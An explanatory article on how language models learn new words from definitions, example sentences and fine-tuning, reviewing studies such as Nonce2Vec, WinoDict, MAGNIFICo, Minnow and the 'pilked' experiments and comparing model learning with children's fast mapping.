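# How language models learn new words from few examples, and the risks this creates

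## What it means for a language model to know a word

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and a chatbot builds its answers by choosing one piece after another. Developers create the model through pretraining. During pretraining, the program predicts each next piece of a body of text, often trillions of words long, and each error slightly changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

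Vocabulary keeps growing after a model's pretraining ends. People name new drugs, make up slang and give old words new senses, and models sometimes produce vocabulary of their own. A coined word is a word newly invented, or an existing word given a new sense, by a person or a model. Researchers who study learning often use nonce words, made-up forms such as "dax" with no established meaning, because no learner can have met them before. A trained model can often learn a new word from a definition or a few sentences and then use it in a new setting. This is useful, but the word can also bring a false claim or a hidden attitude into the model's output, and software that screens text for harmful content may not recognise it.

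A language model's output consists of probabilities, so "knowing" a word has to mean something about how the model uses it. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt, 2025) defines it as knowing both where the word can occur and where it cannot. The second condition matters because a model that expected "dax" after every phrase would do very well on sentences that contain "dax", but would plainly not know the word.

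### How a word becomes numbers

Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that no word list is ever complete, because the larger a collection of text grows, the more distinct words it contains. Models therefore read and write tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single symbols. The most common way to choose the tokens is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. In a toy text made of "set new new renew reset renew", the first merge joins "n" and "e", the next makes "new", and soon the prefix "re" has its own token. Real systems perform tens of thousands of merges and end with vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Common English words mostly get one token each, while a word that was not in the tokenizer's training text is split into pieces. If "lower" were such a word,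 it would become "low" and "er". According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), models could not count the r's in "strawberry" until recently, because they process tokens rather than letters.

Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. In Llama 2-7B, which researchers often use for this kind of study, the list has 4,096 numbers. The embedding of "mouse" is the same whether the sentence is about a rodent or a computer. The model incorporates context in its layers, the successive stages of computation that follow (Llama 2-7B has 32). The two main parts of each layer are attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feedforward network, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. After a few layers, the numbers at "mouse" depend on whether "cheese" or "keyboard" came before it.

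The same mechanism reassembles words that have been split. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) studied words such as "unhappiness", which a tokenizer may cut into "un", "h" and "appiness". The researchers took the model's internal numbers at the last piece, inserted them into a new prompt as if they were a single token, and asked the model to repeat the word. With numbers from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2-7B wrote out the full word in 64% of cases. For about 23% of the words, it never did so, whichever layer the numbers came from. The researchers also shuffled pieces of real words to make nonwords. Using the internal numbers, a simple classifier (a program that labels its input) could tell real words from nonwords with 89% accuracy. So the model's internal state indicates whether a string of tokens is a familiar word.

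Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how models combine the pieces of a split word. Attention passes a weak signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feedforward network combines that signal with the last piece's own embedding. Across twelve models, this happens within the first 6–30% of the layers. The process can fail depending on where the word is split. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model went on to predict words like "technology", but when it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word.

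Kaplan and colleagues describe the feedforward step as retrieval from an inner lexicon. But when Busigin and Pinter gradually increased the step's output from zero, the word's representation improved smoothly rather than at a threshold, which is evidence against a simple lookup. Their method only works for words that also exist as a single token, because it uses that token as the standard for comparison. A newly coined word has no such token and no stored entry to retrieve, so the model has to derive its meaning from its pieces and the surrounding text.

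### The company a word keeps

The text around a word can supply a good deal of its meaning because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth formulated this idea, known as the distributional hypothesis, in the 1950s. Harris noticed, for instance, that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur near the same words.

Take "dax" in three sentences:

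- Mira tuned her dax before the concert.
- The dax needs new strings.
- He held the dax by its neck.

A reader will guess that a dax is a musical instrument, probably something like a violin or guitar. Counting the words that appear near "dax" can lead to the same guess. The table shows how often four context words appear near "dax" in these sentences and near three familiar words in a large body of text. The counts for the familiar words are made up.

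| | tuned | strings | neck | engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dax | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| violin | 20 | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| giraffe | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| car | 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction in space. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For counts like these, 1 means the same direction and 0 means no shared contexts. "Dax" scores 0.92 with "violin", 0.58 with "giraffe" and 0.09 with "car". Three sentences were enough to place "dax" near "violin", though they don't show whether a player bows a dax or plucks it. Three sentences like "I saw a dax yesterday" would have shown almost nothing about what the word means.

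Embeddings are shorter and denser than rows of counts, and models learn them through prediction, but they exploit the same regularity. Older distributional models typically needed hundreds of occurrences to represent a word's meaning well, far more than people need. *Distributional Modeling on a Diet* (Wang, Roller and Erk, 2017) cites the sentence "We found a cute, hairy wampimuk sleeping behind the tree", from which most people conclude that a wampimuk is an animal. The paper tests two kinds of prior knowledge that might make this inference possible: knowing that certain contexts go together (people eat what they cook) and knowing that certain properties go together (mammals tend to have four legs). The models learned better from one exposure when they had first learned such regularities, provided that the one context was informative.

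### Fast mapping in children

The psychological term for such quick learning comes from work with nursery-school children. Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, introduced nineteen three-year-olds to "chromium" as the name of the colour olive green. Instead of giving a lesson, a teacher would point to two trays during an ordinary activity and ask for the chromium one, "not the red one". A child could pick the right tray without noticing the new word. Seven to ten days later, the experimenters tested what the children had learned. About ten weeks later, each child heard the teacher say "chromium" twice more and was tested again.

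The evidence for learning from one exposure is weak. At the first test, 47% of the children gave an acceptable answer when the experimenter asked for the chromium colour, compared with 35% of a group who had never heard the word. Chance could explain that difference. At the second test the figure rose to 63%, but the difference was still just short of statistical significance. Other signs were more persuasive. One child now called olive something like "crum". Of the eight children who understood questions of the form "Is this a colour?" at the first test, four accepted "chromium" and rejected the nonsense word "tearval".

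By the end, eight of the nineteen children had learned nothing about the word, and one had learned it completely. The others had learned only part of its meaning, and sometimes got that wrong. Two thought "chromium" was another name for green. Carey and Bartlett called the first, partial step "fast mapping" and the slow learning that may later complete it "extended mapping".

Guessing a word's meaning is different from retaining it. Munro, Baker and colleagues (2012) note in *Why word learning is not fast* that children rarely keep fast-mapped words for even five minutes. Testing a learner, human or machine, straight after the first encounter therefore measures only the initial guess.

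### Nonce2Vec

*High-risk learning* (Herbelot and Baroni, 2017) introduced Nonce2Vec, an early attempt at fast mapping with word vectors. Nonce2Vec is based on word2vec, a program that learns a vector for each word by predicting the words near it. Herbelot and Baroni began with 259,376 vectors learned from Wikipedia and added one for the new word, starting it at the sum of the vectors of the known words around it. They then trained only that vector. They set the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the vector, to forty times the standard value. This is the "high risk" in the title, because a single sentence can move the vector a long way in either the right or the wrong direction. To limit the risk, they lowered the rate quickly as training went on.

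The first test used definitions. Herbelot and Baroni took the opening sentence of a Wikipedia article, such as the one on insulin, and had the program learn "insulin" afresh from that sentence alone. They then checked where the original vector for "insulin", learned from the whole encyclopedia, ranked among the new vector's nearest neighbours. The median rank was 623, compared with 861 for adding up the context words' vectors and 111,012 for word2vec with its standard settings. A rank of 623 is within the closest quarter of one percent of the vocabulary, which is a strong result from a single sentence but still far from a match.

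Nonce2Vec showed no such gain with ordinary sentences. In this test, it was given two to six sentences about an invented blend of two things, such as "valtuor", a cross between cucumber and celery, and was scored on agreement with people's judgements of what the blend resembles. With six sentences it reached a correlation of 0.39, against 0.41 for plain addition. Herbelot and Baroni suggest two reasons. The sentences came at random from a large collection, and many revealed little about the new word. Also, the most informative sentence did not always come first, but the program made its largest adjustments at the start, so it sometimes adjusted most on the poorest evidence. A definition avoids both problems because it puts the information in one sentence.

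### Learning words the slow way

A model learns nearly all of its words gradually during pretraining. Each occurrence of a word in the training text changes the parameters slightly, and the model's probabilities for the word improve over many occurrences. Children also accumulate evidence about words, but the two processes look different. Ficarra and colleagues tracked the order in which small models acquired common words and found that it did not correlate strongly, on any measure they tried, with the order in which children learn them.

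*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compares how quickly children and language models learn words. Frank used vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in repeatedly for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. He also trained versions of GPT-2, a small and now old design, on between half a million and 24 million words of transcribed speech to children. The larger figure is roughly what a three-year-old has heard.

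Frank pictures each word as a bucket that fills drop by drop as the learner hears it. A child's ability at age *t* is

θ(*t*) = ξ + κ log(*t*/*a*₀) + log *H*

where ξ is the child's basic efficiency, *a*₀ a reference age of 18 months and *H* the number of waking hours per month. The child probably says a word once θ exceeds that word's difficulty. The interesting term is κ. If κ equals 1, every drop is the same size; if it is larger, later drops count for more. In this model a child who grows 10% older multiplies the odds of saying a given word by 1.1 to the power κ. At κ = 1 the odds rise by a tenth, and at κ = 12 they roughly triple.

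Across the five groups of children, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3, while for the language models it was typically 1.16. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. The models showed no comparable change: each proportional increase in data removed the same share of the remaining error. The gap is too wide to be explained by differences in statistical method, and it persisted when Frank applied the estimator used for the models to the children's data. However, parents' reports partly reflect how much a child talks, and a well-fitting curve does not show what causes the acceleration.

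The comparison covers learning during pretraining, not how quickly a large, trained model can learn a word from its prompt. The next section discusses that ability, which Frank notes usually emerges only with far more data than a child receives.

### Where a new meaning can be stored

The prompt, which is the text that a user or developer supplies, can define a new word such as "dax". The model's layers then work out a meaning for the word each time they process that text. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. The model loses the meaning once the definition is no longer in the text. Anyone who can see the whole prompt can read the definition the model was given.

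A word's meaning can also be stored in a single embedding. In Nonce2Vec, an early example, one new vector holds everything the program learned, and the vectors for all other words stay the same. A meaning stored this way lasts beyond one conversation, and deleting the vector removes it. But a person cannot interpret a list of several thousand numbers by reading it, so finding out what the vector contains takes experiments.

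A word's meaning can also be spread across the model's weights, the parameters of its many layers. Pretraining stores words this way, and so does most fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model. Changing the weights to teach the model one word may affect other words, and the word is hard to remove later.

The boundaries are not absolute, because knowledge from across a model's weights can be moved into one vector. Kaplan and colleagues took the internal numbers that a model computes for a multi-token word and added them to its vocabulary as a new entry. The model could then read and write the word as a single token, with no change to its existing parameters.

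### What a word refers to and what it conveys

A word's meaning includes at least its reference, the thing or kind of thing it picks out, and its evaluative connotation, the approval or disapproval it conveys beyond that reference. Jurafsky and Martin contrast "replica" and "reproduction" with "knockoff" and "forgery", and "innocent" with "naive". A shopkeeper might describe a handbag as a "replica" when a customs officer would call it a "forgery".

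The psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues measured connotation in 1957 by having people rate words on three scales: valence (how pleasant), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much in control). Of the three, valence is closest to evaluative connotation. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples of "courageous", which has a valence of 8.0, and "heartbreak", which has a valence of 2.5.

A learner can get right what a word refers to but miss the attitude it conveys, or the reverse. Suppose a fourth sentence about the dax reads "Only show-offs play the dax". A model that had read all four sentences might still describe the instrument correctly but write unfriendly text about dax players. A later section covers how a new word acquires such associations. Reference and attitude are hard to check separately because a model learns both from the surrounding words, and an embedding does not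 store them in separate places. The formal test of synonymy does not help either. It counts two words as synonyms if swapping them never changes whether a sentence is true, so a pair can pass even when one word is approving and the other contemptuous.

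## Learning a word from sentences in the prompt: the Minnow experiments

The Minnow experiments of 2025 measured how well language models learn a word from the prompt alone. Researchers gave models a few sentences containing an unknown word, then tested whether the models could recognise and produce other uses of it. Earlier tests mostly gave models a definition instead.

### Early tests with made-up words

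*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, included a small test with six invented words. A "Gigamuru", for example, was a type of Japanese musical instrument, and to "screeg" something was to swing a sword at it. The researchers wrote all the definitions and a sample sentence for one word, and GPT-3 wrote sentences for the other five. They discarded none of its answers and judged all of them correct or at least plausible. GPT-3 even gave "screeg" a past tense, "screeghed", though its phrase "screeghed at each other" is a little awkward.

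Five sentences judged by eye are weak evidence, and a model can produce a passable sentence by copying. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) shows what two other models, OPT and DeBERTa, wrote when given the same definitions. OPT wrote about seeing "this very cute gigamuru" in the street and "Burringos all over Africa", although a Burringo was defined as a car with very fast acceleration. It had apparently copied from the sample sentence, which was about cute animals in Africa. DeBERTa correctly treated a "yalubalu" as a large vegetable but spelled it "yambolula".

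A better test needs a question that only someone who knows the word can answer. For *WinoDict*, Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2023) built 496 such questions from an older set of puzzles about pronouns. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators. *WinoDict* replaces the two verbs with the invented words "plested" and "sparned" and supplies a dictionary definition of each.

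The largest version of Google's PaLM got 78.6% of the rewritten puzzles right after seeing five solved examples, compared with 95.6% when the puzzles kept their ordinary words. On a second, harder set, it scored 68.5% with the rewritten puzzles and 85.8% with the ordinary words. Ten human volunteers scored 91.7% on the first rewritten set and 83.3% on the second. Without a definition, PaLM scored about 52%, roughly the same as guessing.

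When the researchers gave a synonym instead of a definition, PaLM's score on the first set rose to 88.4%. This suggests that a good part of the difficulty came from understanding the definition, and less from attaching a meaning to an unfamiliar word. The number of tokens in the invented word made no clear difference, but the longest definitions were the hardest to use. PaLM also did worse when the researchers gave an existing word a new meaning, scoring 75.6% and 60.4% on the two sets.

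*MAGNIFICO* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could use new meanings when writing database queries. A user might ask for all "heavy courses", where "heavy" means worth four credits, and the model has to write a query that returns the right rows. Running the query shows whether the model understood. Some models write poor queries even without a new word, so the researchers divided accuracy on questions with the new word by accuracy on questions that stated its meaning. A model that gets 54% of the new-word questions right and 60% of the others scores 90%.

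On a subset of eight meanings, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 91% when a one-line description defined a plausible English word and 86% when it defined a random string of letters. When the description was buried in a conversation of at least 2,000 tokens, the model scored 85% with plausible words and 88% with random strings. Patel and colleagues suggest that a model may overlook a special meaning for a familiar word because the word itself doesn't look unusual. Models also did better when the description came near the end of the prompt. Questions with two new terms were much harder, and most of the eleven models almost always failed them.

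These models are all several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The tests still show that a word is harder to learn when it looks like a familiar word with a different meaning, when its definition is long, when the explanation is far from the question, or when the question contains a second new word.

### Practising on thousands of words

*Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can get better at learning words by practising. Its method, Minnow, gives the model thousands of short exercises in working out a word from its uses, rather than trying to teach it any particular word.

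Each exercise, or episode, has five sentences that share one word. A placeholder token replaces that word wherever it occurs, and a separator token stands between the sentences. For "ski", the model might read:

- Susie learned to ___ last winter.
- The children ___ badly but never fall.
- We drove to the mountains to ___.

The episode would go on to five sentences. The model's task is the same as in pretraining, to predict each next token, so it predicts the second sentence given the first, the third given the first two, and so on. If *x*₁ to *x*₅ are the sentences, training raises

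log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log *p*(*x*₅ | *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄)

where the bar means "given". The later terms grow only if the model makes use of the earlier sentences.

The same placeholder stands for "ski" in one episode and "cellars" in the next, so its embedding cannot hold the meaning of any one word. The model has to infer the meaning from the sentences each time. This is the main difference from Nonce2Vec, which trained a separate vector for each new word.

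Wang and colleagues drew their exercises from two collections of text. One was transcribed speech to children, with 7,790 practice words in 5.8 million tokens. The other was BabyLM, a mix of children's books, dialogue, Wikipedia and other sources, with 15,821 practice words in 7.8 million tokens. Each is roughly as much language as a child hears in a year. The researchers assigned each sentence to at most one practice word, so that the answer to one exercise could not appear in another. They kept a tenth of the words for the final test.

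### Choosing the word that fits

The main test is multiple choice. The model sees a new sentence with a blank and has to decide which of four unknown words belongs there. It knows each candidate only through four study sentences. For each candidate, the researchers put its study sentences before the new sentence and calculate how likely the model finds the new sentence. The candidate that makes it most likely is the model's answer:

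answer = arg max over *c* of *p*(*q* | *x*₁⁽ᶜ⁾, *x*₂⁽ᶜ⁾, *x*₃⁽ᶜ⁾, *x*₄⁽ᶜ⁾)

Here *q* is the new sentence, *c* is one of the four candidates, *x*₁⁽ᶜ⁾ to *x*₄⁽ᶜ⁾ are the study sentences for *c*, and "arg max" gives the candidate with the highest value. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

Suppose the new sentence is "They ___ down the slope" and the four hidden words are "ski", "boil", "cellar" and "amulet". The probabilities below are invented.

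| Study sentences for | They | ___ | down | the | slope | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ski | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| boil | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.00000025 |
| cellar | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.00000001 |
| amulet | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.000000005 |

The sentence is 80 times as likely after the "ski" sentences as after the "boil" sentences, so the model's answer is "ski". "Boil" comes second because it is also a verb, so it fits the blank grammatically. All the products are tiny, but this doesn't affect their ranking.

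Guessing at random would give the right answer 25% of the time. The next table gives the results. "Llama" is Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has eight billion parameters. The untrained version was given "dax" in place of the placeholder.

| | Speech to children | BabyLM |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained from scratch with Minnow | 72% | 77% |
| Llama, no extra training | 71% | 78% |
| Llama, tuned with Minnow | 79% | 87% |
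| Llama, no extra training, new word deleted | 58% | 70% |

The small models had about 90 to 100 million parameters and started from random values, yet they matched a model trained on vastly more text. Minnow shows that a small model can acquire one form of in-context learning from about as much text as a child encounters, if it trains mostly on exercises in that skill. The small models' results are also cleaner evidence of learning, because those models had never seen the test words. Llama had probably seen most of them in pretraining and might have recognised a familiar sentence with a gap in it.

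### Matching topics

The last row of the table is a check on the test itself. The researchers deleted the unknown word from every sentence, leaving no word to learn, and Llama still scored 58% and 70%. This is possible because sentences that use the same word tend to be about the same things. In the invented example, "slope" is ten times as likely after sentences about snow as after sentences about cellars. Even after removing the column for the blank, "ski" still leads by a factor of 40.

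So before tuning, most of Llama's advantage over guessing required no knowledge of the word. On BabyLM, having "dax" in the sentences added only eight points to the score Llama got from the surrounding topics alone. Tuning added another eight, but this test alone cannot show whether the tuned model had become better at learning words or at matching topics.

Wang and colleagues therefore used a second test, in which the topic doesn't help. The model sees one study sentence for each of two unknown words from different word classes. One might be "A ___ needs two people", where the blank must be a noun, and the other "She ___ at the group", where it must be a verb. The new sentence is about something unrelated, such as a colonel who "___ us to a hotel", so the only useful clue is the grammatical role of the missing word.

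On this test, where guessing gives 50%, Llama scored 64% before tuning and 83% after. Before tuning, it had a strong bias toward verbs when choosing between a noun and a verb. It was right for 99% of the sentences that needed a verb but only 43% of those that needed a noun. Tuning raised accuracy on the noun sentences to 75% and left accuracy on the verb sentences almost unchanged. Accuracy at telling verbs from adverbs rose from 53%, close to guessing, to 79%.

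The small models' results were less even. The one trained on BabyLM averaged 77%, but the one trained on speech to children scored only 38.5% on verbs and adverbs, which is worse than guessing.

The word-class test rules out topic matching, but a model can pass it without learning what the word means. For example, it could treat "dax" as a noun without having learned whether a dax is a violin or a giraffe. Together, the two tests show that tuning improved the learning of grammar from a single sentence and probably improved the learning of meaning too.

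### What training two tokens shows

When Wang and colleagues tuned Llama, they froze every layer and trained only the input and output embeddings of two tokens, the placeholder and the separator. In Llama-3 8B, these embeddings are four lists of 4,096 numbers, or about 16,000 of the model's eight billion parameters.

Those layers combine clues from several sentences. Since they did not change, the model must already have had this ability after pretraining, and the plain prompt did not fully bring it out. The trained embeddings probably serve as cues. The placeholder marks a word whose meaning has to come from its other uses, and the separator marks the start of another sentence with the same word.

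Part of the improvement may be due to the made-up words used in the untrained condition. There, "dax" replaced words of every kind, which could turn "Susie goes skiing in the winter" into "Susie goes dax in the winter", and the odd grammar may have misled the model. The definition tests used "wug", a made-up word that linguists have used since 1958, when it was the name of a birdlike creature in a well-known experiment with children. Llama sometimes defined its unknown word as "a type of bird". The placeholder token has no such history. This explanation also implies that the ability was present before tuning and that something in the prompt interfered with it.

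A poor score with one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model can't learn something from its prompt. Sixteen thousand numbers were enough to raise a score from 64% to 83%.

### Sentences and definitions

Recognising where a word belongs is easier than using it. Wang and colleagues also had the models write a new sentence for each word, and used GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to choose the better of two sentences. It chose the tuned model's sentence for 52% of the BabyLM words and the untrained model's for 32%, and the rest were ties. For definitions, the figures were 39% and 29%.

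The researchers also used words from the chimera test, which Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues created in 2017. Each of its 33 words stands for a blend of two things, such as a cello and a bagpipe, so a model cannot just match it to an existing word. The study sentences are real sentences about one of the two things, with its name removed. GPT-4o again picked the tuned model more often, by 55% to 42%. But when the researchers started from the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, the untuned model beat the tuned one by 52% to 36%.

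The tuned model's sentences show that it learned the words only partly. For a blend of a ladle and a colander, it wrote about putting chicken in one and covering it with cold water, which is a sensible use of a kitchen container. It mistook a blend of a cello and a bagpipe for a musical form that could be the first movement of a piece, while the untrained model described the same instrument as a small, furry creature with a long tail.

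Definitions often captured the general idea but lost a distinguishing detail. In one study sentence, a collector examines an antique watch and sighs that it is a "swiz", to the seller's disappointment. The tuned model defined the word as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic". A swiz is a deception or trick, so the definition omits the intent to deceive. Few readers could have recovered that intent from the sentence, since the seller may have believed the watch was real. But a model that had learned "swiz" this way could call an honest mistake a swiz, accusing someone of deception without any sign that it was doing so.

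The tuned model made a worse mistake with "impeach." From a sentence about lawyers who tried to impeach the credibility of witnesses, it concluded that the word meant to make something more convincing or believable, the opposite of its actual meaning. Words with opposite meanings often fit the same sentence, and lawyers do try to strengthen the credibility of some witnesses as well as attack that of others. One more example sentence might have made the meaning clear. The untrained model happened to define the word correctly.

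A model can also use a word properly while saying something false. After seeing four study sentences about the Hittites, an ancient people, the tuned model wrote that they lived in the area of Turkey, which is true but copied from one of those sentences. When the researchers let the model choose less predictable words, it wrote that Hittite alchemists had first popularised the ouroboros, the symbol of a snake eating its tail, but the earliest known ouroboros is in an Egyptian text. This claim would still pass a test of word use, because it correctly treats "Hittite" as the name of an ancient people.

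### How the meaning reaches a later use

Minnow's placeholder is a single token, but an ordinary coined word is usually split into several, which the model must first combine. Busigin and Pinter showed that this step depends heavily on the signal that attention passes from the earlier tokens to the last one. They split "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". Llama 2-7B recombined "poor" well and "error" badly. They then copied the attention output at the final "or" in one early layer, taken while the model processed "poor", into the same place while it processed "error". By the late layers, the model's internal state at that position resembled "poor".

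Longer words need only a few more layers. The pieces of a two-piece word came together by layer 2 of 32, and those of a six-piece word by layer 6. When Kaplan and colleagues swapped, deleted or inserted a letter, the model still matched about 40% of the misspelled words to the correct ones. This helps with typing errors, but it suggests that a model could read a coined word as a misspelling of a familiar one.

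Attention also works across sentences. If a prompt has "Mira tuned her dax" followed by "He held the dax by its neck", the model can use "tuned" from the first sentence when it processes the second "dax". The second sentence doesn't change the internal numbers at the first "dax", and the meaning builds up at later uses of the word.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, observed this with familiar words in new roles. They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid. They generated a long list of words by stepping between neighbouring squares, and gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B without mentioning the grid. To predict the next word, the model had to learn which words were neighbours.

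As the list grew longer, the model's internal numbers for the words arranged themselves like the grid. Park and colleagues measured this with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

*E* = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

*A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise, and *h*ᵢ is the average of the model's internal numbers for word *i*. For example, two neighbours with averages at (1, 2) and (2, 4) add 1² + 2² = 5 to the total, called the energy. A low energy means that neighbours on the grid are close together inside the model. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. Copying does not explain this result, because a program that only repeated pairs it had already seen would have improved along a different curve.

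In another experiment, the researchers arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring. The usual order from Monday to Sunday remained the strongest pattern in the model's internal numbers, and the scrambled order appeared as a weaker one. Given enough text, the model still predicted well in the new order. A familiar word given a new sense therefore seems to keep its old sense as well, which fits the lower scores for redefined words in WinoDict and for words with a contrary meaning in MAGNIFICo.

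### Learning a meaning and using it

An internal pattern is useful only if the model can draw on it later. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) repeated the grid experiment with four newer open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 series and OLMo-2-13b. The models predicted the next word well when they continued the list directly, but struggled when the list was in a user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, only a few tokens later. The grid was equally clear in their internal numbers in both cases.

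In a second, harder task, the models saw the list and then pairs of words that followed a rule, such as "go two squares down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. On a grid of sixteen words, they were right about 40% of the time. When the prompt stated the position of every word, some models passed 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The models' internal numbers for the words were also less grid-like in the example pairs than in the original list, which suggests that the models had not fully carried the pattern over.

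Lepori and colleagues also tested leading closed reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. These succeeded sometimes but not reliably. Positions on a grid are very different from ordinary word meanings, and newer models may do better. Still, the results are a reason for caution about experiments like Minnow's, which test the new word right after the study sentences. A model that can continue a list of examples may fail to use what it learned in the next task, just as children's early success in fast mapping may not last.

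Copying remains the hardest alternative explanation to rule out when a prompt contains examples. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) invents new word stems and endings for every prompt, so that nothing memorised in training can help. The model then chooses between a form that follows the rule behind the examples and a form that repeats the ending of the closest example. A model that only copies will pick the second form, which is wrong.

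The other solution is to give no examples. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) described fictional languages in plain English and asked models to write in or translate into them. The rules went against common patterns in real languages, so a model that relied on familiar word sequences would tend to get them wrong. The researchers collected 50 answers per rule from each of five set-ups: GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model with no instruction training, and Qwen with and without a chain of thought.

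Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules by most models. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Llama's answers shifted only weakly in the right direction, and all the models still tended strongly toward familiar phrasing. Zimmerman and colleagues chose models close to plain next-token prediction even though this meant weaker performance, so these results underestimate what the strongest current models can do with a description alone.

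## Learning a word by fine-tuning on sentences: the new-verb experiments

A model can retain a word learned through fine-tuning after the conversation ends, unlike one learned from the prompt. In *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, Misra and Kim (2024) measured how much a model can learn from fine-tuning on one sentence. They trained small models on a sentence with the invented verb "pilked", then tested the verb in a pattern the models had never seen it in.

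English has two patterns for verbs of giving, the double-object form ("Mira gave Luna a treat") and the "to" form ("Mira gave a treat to Luna"). "Give" allows both, but "explain me the rule" sounds wrong to most speakers. A learner who has seen a verb in only one form has no direct evidence about the other.

### Learning "pilked" from one sentence

Misra and Kim first trained five small models of the same design, each with about eight million parameters, on about four million words of speech to American children. For each trial, they added "pilked" to a model's vocabulary as a single token with a random embedding. They then trained the model for a set number of steps on a short introduction followed by one sentence using the verb. A typical sentence was "Jenny pilked it to a boy with blue pants", after an introduction that mentioned Jenny and a ball.

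Training changed only the new word's embedding, so everything the model learned about "pilked" was in 256 numbers. Misra and Kim kept the version of the embedding with which the model best recognised "pilked" as a verb. They measured this on 400 other sentences, half with a gap for a verb and half with a gap for a noun or adjective. The models therefore had slightly more help than a single sentence would give, although the 400 sentences never changed the embedding directly.

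The test sentences came from recorded speech to children that the models had not trained on. Misra and Kim found 160 double-object sentences and 95 "to" sentences, and replaced the verb in each with "pilked". A model that had learned the verb from a "to" sentence was tested on double-object sentences such as "I pilked you a present", and vice versa.

The score for a test sentence is its average log probability per token:

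score = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *t*ᵢ is the token at position *i*. Dividing by *n* keeps long sentences from scoring lower just because they are long. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means the sentence is more likely under the model. Suppose a model gives the five words of "I pilked you a present" the probabilities 0.1, 0.01, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.02. With natural logarithms, the score is −3.00. If training makes "you" four times as likely after "pilked", the score rises to −2.73.

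Misra and Kim scored only the form that the model had not seen, and looked at which training sentences led to higher scores. They did not compare matched pairs, such as "pilked papa an apple" and "pilked an apple to papa", so a higher score may mean that the model accepts the verb in the new form, or only that it predicts sentences with "pilked" better in general.

### Which sentences taught the most

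The researchers varied five properties of the recipient and of the thing given: whether it was a pronoun, whether it was alive, whether it was definite ("the ball" rather than "a ball"), whether the introduction had mentioned it, and how many words long it was. This gave 756 workable combinations for each form and 36,288 training sentences in all.

The most helpful sentences followed a habit of English speakers, who tend to put short, familiar things first and long, new things later. Misra and Kim turned this into a number:

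total = recipient points + theme points + length term

Linguists call the thing given the "theme." The recipient and the theme can each earn up to four points. For example, the first phrase earns a point if it is a pronoun, and the second earns one if it is a full noun phrase. Animate recipients and inanimate themes also earn a point, and the length term is positive when the shorter phrase comes first. "Laura pilked her a box with blocks" scores 10.09, while the very awkward "Mark pilked a cup with water her" scores −2.09.

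Of 128 ways of assigning the points, this one best predicted the models' behaviour in both directions. The phrase right after the verb had about three times the effect of the phrase after that. The estimated effects were 0.120 and 0.037 when the models learned from double-object sentences, and 0.154 and 0.046 when they learned from "to" sentences.

One explanation is that learners infer what a verb allows from unnatural choices of form. Most speakers would prefer the double-object form, "Jenny pilked me a ball with stars", to "Jenny pilked a ball with stars to me". A learner who meets the second sentence could conclude that the verb doesn't allow the double-object form, since the speaker would otherwise have used it. "Jenny pilked it to a boy with blue pants" doesn't support that conclusion, because the "to" form is the natural choice there. Linguists call this kind of inference statistical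 preemption. The results fit this explanation, but they may instead arise because natural sentences produce a better embedding for "pilked", and scores without matched pairs can't distinguish between the two.

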